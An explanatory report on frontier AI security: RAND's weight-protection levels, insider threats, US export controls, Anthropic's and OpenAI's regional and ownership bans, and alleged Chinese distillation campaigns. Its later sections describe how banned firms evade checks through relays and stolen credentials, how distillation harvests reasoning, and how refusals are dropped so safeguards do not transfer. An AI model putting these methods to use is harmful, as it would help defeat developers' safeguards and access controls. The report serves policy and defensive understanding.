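# Export controls, foreign-adversary bans and insider-threat practices at frontier AI companies

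## What are AI companies guarding, and against whom?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A model that helps a customer write software or plan an experiment can do the same for a hostile government, so foreign states, rival firms and criminals all have reasons to want one without its maker's permission. In response, developers turn away certain customers and try to keep spies and disloyal employees away from their most valuable files. They also follow export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, and lobby over these rules.

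These measures protect different things. An engineer in San Francisco can still copy a file if customers in China are banned, and securing a server doesn't stop a customer from opening an account under a false name.

### What there is to take

The most valuable single object an AI developer owns is the file of its model's weights, the very large set of numbers the model learns during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, compares the reported cost of training, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, with the estimated cost of running such a model, half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able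 to work it out from the weights. The developer could not then see or refuse the thief's requests to the model.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a cap on how fast data can leave the protected network (an egress limit) makes theft slower and easier to notice. Developers can also keep every copy in a few monitored places and require a second employee to approve access, a rule known as two-party control. These measures are useful only if the developer has not published the weights, since anyone can download published weights.

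Research secrets are the methods behind the model: how to design it, prepare its data, train it cheaply and get more out of it afterwards. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can keep using a stolen method to improve how they build each new generation of models, while stolen weights provide one model that is ready to run. The method is worth much less to a group that lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though such a group could sell it to someone who has them.

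Methods are harder to guard than weights because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and the important ones can be short. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on how much data can leave a network cannot catch such a leak. The main protection is compartmentalisation, which gives employees access only to the projects they work on, so that few people know the whole recipe.

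Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, they send the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, which takes only accounts, money and some computing power. The defences RAND lists include limits on how many queries one set of credentials can make, and automated and human checks that block suspicious queries. Refusing customers by location or ownership serves the same purpose. A developer that sells access can make copying slower and more expensive but cannot prevent it completely, because every answer it sells could be used as training material.

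Direct use is the smallest gain for an adversary and the easiest to get. An operative opens an account and asks the model for help with, for example, malicious code. That help lasts only as long as the account, and the developer can watch the requests, refuse them or shut the account. Developers guard against this with terms of service that exclude certain countries and territories (unsupported regions), identity checks on customers, and filters on what the model will answer. RAND's 2024 study did not cover misuse of ordinary customer access, so a developer could score well on the security scale described below and still serve an adversary.

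### Who might take it

The least capable attacker is the lone criminal or hobbyist, who tries known tricks on many targets and moves on when they fail. Professional hackers have more skill and their own tools, but mostly look for easy openings. Rival companies can do more. RAND puts industrial espionage organisations in the same class as the better-known criminal hacking groups, able to keep a team of professionals on one target for months. A rival after research secrets may not need hackers, because people change jobs and take what they know with them. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated former employees as a feasible route even for the weakest attackers.

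Current employees pose a different danger. A disgruntled researcher has little money and perhaps no training in breaking into systems, but already has a working password and a good idea of where things are. RAND places such insiders in the same class as the criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. Insider threat here means the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, by choice or under pressure. Staff who are merely careless also cause plenty of harm.

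State intelligence services have the most resources. Besides staff and money, they have legal protection at home, the power to intercept communications, and stockpiles of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred substantial operations a year, and that they reserve their best efforts for a few targets.

When a state recruits an employee, it combines the employee's access with its intelligence service's money, patience and technical help. Recruitment is also easier than most people assume, according to RAND. Recruiters can hide that they work for a foreign government and tailor their story to the target. They can pose as transparency advocates to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as people who want to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. Loyalty to one's country offers little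 protection against this approach. An agent may also coerce employees by persuading them to copy one harmless file and then threatening to expose them, or by threatening their relatives. A patient service can train a promising candidate before they apply for the job.

At least one developer has said openly that its defences do not cover every attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes protections for the company's more capable models against most attackers without state backing, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, whether through new hacking techniques or through "insider compromise". It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The company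 had little to gain from publishing these exclusions, which is a reason to take them at face value.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report supplied a common scale for how well a developer protects its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from password theft to armed break-in. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND then drew up a set of defences for each class, numbered SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also have the defences listed for SL1 and SL2.

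| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough size of one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
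| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with far less money but real access | Insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits on data output built into hardware, occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors |
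| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network except in production, supervised access for everyone |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for defending against ordinary insiders. SL2 does not account for them, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An insider directed by a state falls under SL4 or SL5, because the state's resources are behind the theft.

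RAND describes SL5, the top of its scale, more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to reach with the technology then available, and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In 2025 IFP published a proposal by Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, for a national effort to reach SL5.

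RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but were far apart on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A level is therefore an informed estimate of what a set of defences would stop, and one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine can defeat those defences. A company's level for its weights also doesn't apply to its research secrets, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel scale. A company might sensibly aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods.

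### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the relevant export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most trade doesn't require a licence, but exporters need one from BIS for certain items, destinations, uses and recipients.

A company may need a licence for several reasons. Its product may match an entry on BIS's control list, or its customer may plan a restricted use, such as military intelligence work in certain countries. BIS may also notify the company confidentially, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026 about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

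The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. Section 734.13 of the EAR, published as BIS's *Export*, covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also covers releasing technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version that machines run. BIS's *Release* defines "release" to include letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, as well as spoken or written exchanges, so a conversation can be an export.

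Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a company in California, and a colleague shows her source code controlled by the EAR. The law treats this as an export to China, so the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the code there. The rule stops applying if she becomes a permanent resident. It also does not apply to refugees and others with protected status, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

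AI models fit these definitions awkwardly. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but not its weights or code, and BIS has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, adds that BIS stated in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. On that reading, selling a foreigner an account is not ordinarily an export. Giving a foreigner the weights probably is, since the weights and the architecture together make up the working model. But BIS has no list entry covering weights, because the one that would have covered them was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded in May 2025.

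BIS has gone further in regulating remote use of chips. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which include China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close a gap that let buyers rent in a third country the hardware they could not import.

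### Which governments count as adversaries

The Commerce Department keeps a formal list of foreign adversaries. As of 7 August 2026, the text in eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, named these:

- China, including Hong Kong and Macau
- Cuba
- Iran
- North Korea
- Russia
- the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, listed as the "Maduro Regime"

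The department made this list only for an executive order on the security of the technology supply chain and the rules under that order, which deal mainly with foreign technology coming into the United States. The EAR use separate country groups to determine whether an export needs a licence. The Justice Department also keeps its own list for its rules on sensitive personal data. eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* gives that list, which has the same five states but names Venezuela itself instead of Maduro.

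### What the law compels and what companies choose

A developer must get a licence where the EAR require one, including for what it shows its own foreign staff, and must obey or challenge any is-informed letter it receives. It must also comply with sanctions, which the Treasury Department runs separately and which already cover some cloud services in Russia's case. Much of what developers do against adversaries beyond this is their own policy. Where sanctions do not apply, the EAR have not ordinarily required developers to refuse a customer in China who only wants to send questions to a model. RAND's levels are not binding, and RAND stressed that they are not a compliance regime.

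Companies' own rules and legal requirements can overlap. Anthropic noted, for example, that its risk report might also help satisfy some regulatory requirements. But a company can loosen its own rules without asking anyone. Earlier editions of Anthropic's safety policy listed specific controls required at each level of protection, and the company has since dropped those lists because it found them too rigid.

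## Which countries and owners do the companies refuse to serve?

OpenAI and Anthropic at first restricted customers by location. In September 2025 Anthropic also began restricting them by ownership, so that a Chinese firm could no longer qualify by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

### Lists of supported countries

Both companies publish a list of the places they serve and refuse customers everywhere else. Customers' software sends requests to OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface). OpenAI warns that anyone who uses the API from an unlisted place, or offers access to it there, may lose their account. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of excluded countries, so it doesn't have to explain why a particular country is unsupported.

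OpenAI's list of supported countries includes Afghanistan, but Anthropic's does not, according to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The article also names Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Myanmar and Yemen as missing from Anthropic's list. Anthropic therefore excludes every state on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries and at least five others.

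Until mid-2024 OpenAI did not enforce its list strictly. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, was officially unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong, and China also blocked the app. But developers in China could get around this by using the API, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. Accounts differ on how easy this was. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that developers needed proxies, which are servers elsewhere that pass requests on. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI blocked requests when it detected a proxy but seems to have answered other requests from countries it did not support.

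In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would cut off their access from 9 July. A spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reports that the measure also applied to North Korea, Iran and Russia. OpenAI gave no specific reason. It was enforcing an existing rule more strictly. The rule still depended on where a request came from, so a Chinese company could keep buying access through an office abroad.

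### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic set out to close that route with a notice dated 4 September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. It bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies based in unsupported regions.

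A company under the control of a state such as China can be legally required to hand over data or help the intelligence services. Anthropic's main argument was that neither an office abroad nor staff who disliked such orders would protect the company from them. The company might also use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to build products that end up serving the military, or use distillation to improve its own models and compete with American firms. This last reason fits Anthropic's commercial interests as well as American security, because refusing service would hold back Anthropic's rivals.

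An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Earlier that week Anthropic had put its revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year, so the loss would have been a few per cent. The estimate comes from the company, which had a reason to make the loss look substantial.

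The present wording took effect on 12 November 2026. It excludes an entity if people or organisations in an unsupported region own a majority of it or control it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The 50% threshold in the 2025 notice mentioned only stakes held by companies, and the newer wording makes clear that stakes held by individuals count too. The ban also applies to an excluded company's employees in supported countries such as Germany, so an engineer in Berlin who works for a company registered in Russia may not use Claude.

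Several Russian outlets presented this as a new ban. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November lists of supported countries, found them identical, and disputed that the ban was new. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that, before going public, Anthropic wanted to eliminate revenue from customers who broke its regional policy. That motive is plausible, but only Kommersant has reported it.

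### How the companies' terms compare

OpenAI and Anthropic now differ most on ownership and on models that anyone can download.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Countries excluded | All those not on its list. In 2024 these included China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela | All those not on its list, including the eleven that Sputnik names |
| Does ownership count? | No, by Anthropic's account in December 2025. The country list concerns where people use or offer access | Yes, if people or organisations in an unsupported region own a majority or have control |
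| Sales through cloud providers and other platforms | Since 20 November 2026, platforms that connect users directly to its models have needed approval | The regional rules apply, and resale needs approval |
| Open-weight models | Has published some, such as gpt-oss, which anyone can download | Has not published Claude's weights |

Both sets of terms are least clear about sales through other companies. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude on Google's cloud already limited use to supported countries. The ownership rule also covers organisations that reach Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that, when the rule came out, Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce the rule with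 cloud resellers.

OpenAI's approval rule is aimed at a similar gap. It applies to services such as model routers, which pass a customer's request to one of several companies' models. Customers hold accounts with the router, so OpenAI may never learn who they are. For approval, the operator must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. EconoTimes does not mention any test of who owns the operator or its customers.

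Google also limits its Gemini API to listed regions, which did not include mainland China in 2025. Google, Meta and xAI have published the weights of some models, including Gemma, Llama and Grok-1. Regional terms do little to restrict who uses such a model, although its licence can forbid certain uses or users.

### Is Anthropic the only one?

*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee by Anthropic's head of national security, describes Anthropic as the only frontier AI company that refuses to serve firms whose majority owners are from regions like China, wherever the firms are located. If that was correct, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had no such rule in December 2025.

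Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) said Anthropic was the first US AI company to limit sales to China, which overlooks OpenAI's block fourteen months earlier. Tom's Hardware was more careful, calling the move the first time a provider had pre-emptively cut off access because of who owned the customer. The Decoder also called it a first for a major US AI company.

These reports are good evidence that Anthropic was first, but weaker evidence that it was still the only one three months later. None of them reviews the terms of Google, Meta or xAI. The claim should also be read narrowly, because US sanctions already require every American company to refuse businesses that are at least half owned by sanctioned people or firms. Anthropic differed by applying an ownership test to a whole country's companies, including the many that are not under sanctions.

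### How a company applies a ban

The easiest check uses the connection's location. Every device online has an IP address, which usually shows its country, and a developer can block traffic from places not on its list. This stops a Canadian tourist in Shanghai, whom Anthropic's rules exclude during the visit, but misses a Shanghai resident who uses a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country.

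Phone and payment checks add some evidence about where a customer lives. A developer can ask for a phone number at sign-up and look at its country code. When Anthropic declines a card, it tells the customer to check that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported billing location. Someone with a friend or a bank account abroad can pass both checks, but they make it harder to open hundreds of accounts.

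Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. It may ask for a government ID and a selfie if, for example, a user connects from an unsupported region or appears to be reselling an account, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A passport proves a user's identity and nationality, so it is an awkward way to enforce a policy based on where users are and whom they work for.

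Ownership is the hardest thing to screen. A developer can ask a business customer who its shareholders are and check the answer against company registers, but some registers are closed to the public and some owners hold their shares through others. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service, but set out no method for tracing owners. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, the developer may also depend on what that provider has found out.

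Anthropic's contract lets it suspend a business customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the regional policy, without first proving who owns the company. A separate clause bars customers from giving access to people or countries when US export or sanctions law forbids it.

Anthropic has stepped up efforts to detect indirect access since reports that Chinese companies were using overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

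### A worked example of the 50% line

Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 80% of a Malaysian software firm. The Singapore company is banned because its Shanghai parent owns more than half of it. Whether the Malaysian firm is also banned depends on how indirect ownership is calculated. If the stakes are multiplied, the Shanghai company owns 48% of the firm, which is too little for a ban. If a majority stake at each step is enough, the firm is banned.

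One method is to multiply the shares along the chain, which gives the Shanghai company a 48% economic interest in the Malaysian firm (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48). That is just under the threshold, so the firm could stay a customer.

The other method follows US sanctions practice. The Treasury Department treats a company as blocked if blocked owners hold 50% or more of it, and then counts that company's stakes in other firms in full. Under this method, the Singapore company counts as Chinese because of the 60% stake, and so does its entire 80% stake in the Malaysian firm. Since 80% is more than half, the Malaysian firm is banned.

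With a single chain of owners, multiplying is always more lenient, because the product can exceed 50% only if every link does. It can be stricter when there are two chains. Suppose the Shanghai company owns 40% of the Malaysian firm directly, and 40% of a Singapore company that holds the other 60%. Multiplying along each chain and adding the results gives 40% + 24% = 64%, which triggers a ban. Under the sanctions method, the Singapore company's stake doesn't count because the Shanghai company doesn't own a majority of it, and the direct 40% stake is too small to trigger a ban.

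Anthropic's notice does not settle which method applies, because it does not define "directly or indirectly". In the original example this probably makes no difference. The 50% line is only one case of a wider rule against companies under the control of an unsupported region, and the commercial terms state that "including" is not limiting. With 60% of the votes in the Singapore company, the Shanghai company can normally decide how the Singapore company votes its 80% in Malaysia, which gives it control regardless of the multiplied figure. The Malaysian firm would have a better argument if the Shanghai company's shares carried few votes, or if an agreement gave the other shareholders the final say. Even then, Anthropic could suspend the firm on a reasonable belief and leave it to argue its case afterwards.

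### The case against the bans

The executive who gave the revenue estimate accepted that some business would go to competitors, but Anthropic said the rule was necessary to deal with a significant problem. But if other American developers keep selling to the same Chinese-owned firms, Anthropic loses the revenue and the firms still get an American model. The rule does more for US security if competitors adopt it too, and Chhabra's statement suggests that none had by December 2025.

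Critics also argue that bans push customers towards Chinese models. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, the Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu invited its customers to switch. Alibaba's cloud business offered free tokens and prices below OpenAI's. In September 2025, within hours of Anthropic's announcement, Zhipu released a kit for moving from Claude to its own GLM-4.5 model, with 20 million free tokens and a developer package at a fraction of Claude's price. Lo (2026) argues in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting off foreigners, as the US government's later order on two Anthropic models did, draws the world's attention to China's open alternatives.

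Zhipu's offer shows that a rival saw an opening, but not how many customers accepted it. Anthropic argues more broadly that selling to Chinese firms would strengthen them more than refusing does. Chhabra compared AI with 5G mobile networks, where he said Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese firms were strong enough to compete worldwide. He warned against supplying Chinese-controlled platforms with American models for the same reason. The Decoder doubted that the ban would have much effect in China at first, because Chinese companies already had capable models of their own. It expected a significant effect only once training runs on advanced chips, such as the Nvidia chips China cannot buy, became much larger than those possible on Chinese hardware.

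Ordinary users have the strongest complaint about these restrictions. The Chinese government and OpenAI both block people in China from using ChatGPT. People in Yemen and Myanmar cannot use Claude, though neither country is on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" for its regional limits in general, but its detailed reasons concern companies that a state can give orders to.

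The checks can also shut out people whom the policy does not exclude. Some users told EconoTimes that Anthropic had accepted their Chinese passports and later closed their accounts, in one case after a second review. Others kept their access after similar checks. Some reported interrupted work and support pages that led them back to where they started. In October 2026, Meduza reported complaints from Russian passport holders. These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have been connecting from an unsupported region. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not released totals for identity checks or account closures, so outsiders cannot tell how often it shuts out users its policy allows.

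## Do the bans stop adversaries from using or copying the models?

Chinese companies kept using Claude after Anthropic banned them in September 2025. The ban makes access more expensive and less reliable, because a banned company has to find a middleman and replace accounts as Anthropic closes them. It has not prevented large-scale access, and Anthropic counted far more suspected copying in the summer of 2026 than in February. Nearly all the evidence comes from the American companies that made the accusations. They have published totals and descriptions, but outsiders cannot see the logs behind them.

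### How banned users get in

Some Chinese companies bought access abroad. According to Free Press Journal, the *Financial Times* found in July 2026 that the payments company Ant had given staff corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which created TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they accessed through VPNs. Other companies got access through foreign subsidiaries that used cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. The *Financial Times* reported that these practices did not appear to break US or Chinese law. They did break Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic had to find and close the accounts itself.

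When Anthropic tightened its checks in mid-2026, it monitored signs such as the time zone set on a user's computer. It also targeted "transfer stations", services that relay customers' requests through overseas Claude accounts. A time zone is weak evidence by itself, because people travel with their laptops, but it can help when it conflicts with other information about the account.

A relay service is harder to shut out than a subsidiary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), these services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and also use credentials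 stolen from legitimate customers. A request sent with stolen credentials appears to come from a business Anthropic has already approved, so checking who owns the business will not catch it.

Some relay operators save and sell the conversations that pass through their services. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company SenseTime included transcripts from data vendors in its training material. A company that buys transcripts doesn't have to contact Anthropic, so rules about who can be a customer don't stop it.

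If Anthropic's accusations are true, people working for hostile governments have also used Claude without knowing it, despite the bans. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of silently forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic says DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did the same with requests from an IT operator who was handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry.

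Scientists at state institutions have also gained access to the models. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped with weapons. In one case, a customer of a relay service took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. The relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who all appeared to Anthropic as a single account.

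### How distillation works

Unlike ordinary use, distillation leaves a banned company with something to keep after its accounts are closed. Researchers call the model they copy from the teacher and the one they train the student. The usual steps are:

1. The developer writes a large set of prompts about the skills it wants, such as fixing software or using tools.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
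3. It removes poor answers and puts the rest into a consistent format.
4. It trains the student to reproduce them.

The last step is called supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Training compares those probabilities with the token the teacher actually wrote. For an answer of T tokens, the quantity to minimise is

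loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

where p is the student's probability. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.2, that word adds about 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the word adds only 0.22. Repeated over millions of words, these small corrections make the student answer more like the teacher.

A developer that distils its own model can train the new model on the probabilities the original assigns to every possible next word, which carry more information than the chosen word alone. An outside customer usually sees only the text and so needs more examples.

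Copiers can also use the model they are copying to grade their own model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and that other copiers wanted Claude to produce tens of thousands of new tasks for this kind of training.

The most valuable output is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. This reasoning shows the student model how to solve a hard problem, which the answer alone does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes it as a prime target in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

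Distillation doesn't reveal the teacher model's weights, architecture or training methods. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the student model's gain depends partly on how many outputs its developer collects and how much computing power is available for training. A small or badly prepared student will imitate the style of an expert answer but still get the problem wrong.

However, distilling a frontier model can improve a student model well beyond the subjects in the transcripts. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about either. It also found that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over, which is unsurprising because a developer collecting useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals.

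### The alleged campaigns

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, when it told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. It did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at *Nature* that R1, the model in question, had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by AI.

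Google disclosed in early 2026 that it had disrupted attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic has given far more detail than Google. It made accusations in February, June and September 2026 and measured the activity in "exchanges", each a request and the model's reply.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
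|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Share of about 24,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Share of about 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | About 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
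| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The June figures come from a letter Anthropic sent to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so they cannot be added together.

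Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its own Qwen models. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second.

The campaign continued after Anthropic found it. If no day exceeded 3 million exchanges, the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June account for at most 108 million of the 151 million. At least 43 million must have come after the period the letter covers, when Anthropic already knew enough to accuse Alibaba by name.

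The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much anyone learned, though, because exchanges spent cleaning up data are less useful for training a model than the same number of new examples of expert reasoning. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were customers' requests passed on to Claude, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi fed its own users' conversations to Claude and kept the results as training data. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant, for work on its training systems and model design. All of these uses break Anthropic's rules.

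Anthropic says it has not seen any attempt to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. It gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models' safeguards were weaker. The White House has separately claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

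### Who can check the accusations?

Tracing copied answers to a particular company is difficult because the companies share middlemen who relay their requests. Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account or internet address may therefore identify only the middleman, not the customer.

In February Anthropic described the evidence linking the accounts to each company. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details sent with each message. Those accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in sync. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected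 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also said that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own systems.

This kind of evidence could identify a culprit, and Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its conclusions. But it has not released the metadata, and readers cannot tell how many exchanges it ties to a named employee and how many it added because they followed the same pattern. The September claims also vary in strength. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu's employees change targets, which is direct evidence. Its case that MiniMax secretly runs a relay service through a shell company is more circumstantial. The service offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's.

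The US government has since backed the general accusation. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press). The agencies said Chinese developers had been distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said the developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

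The advisory is only partly independent evidence, because Anthropic shares what it finds with the authorities. But the agencies probably had at least one other source, since their list differs from Anthropic's. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which is Zhipu's brand outside China. The seven companies Anthropic accused in September include Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun.

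China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress in AI came from self-reliance. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June letter when the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* covered it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back.

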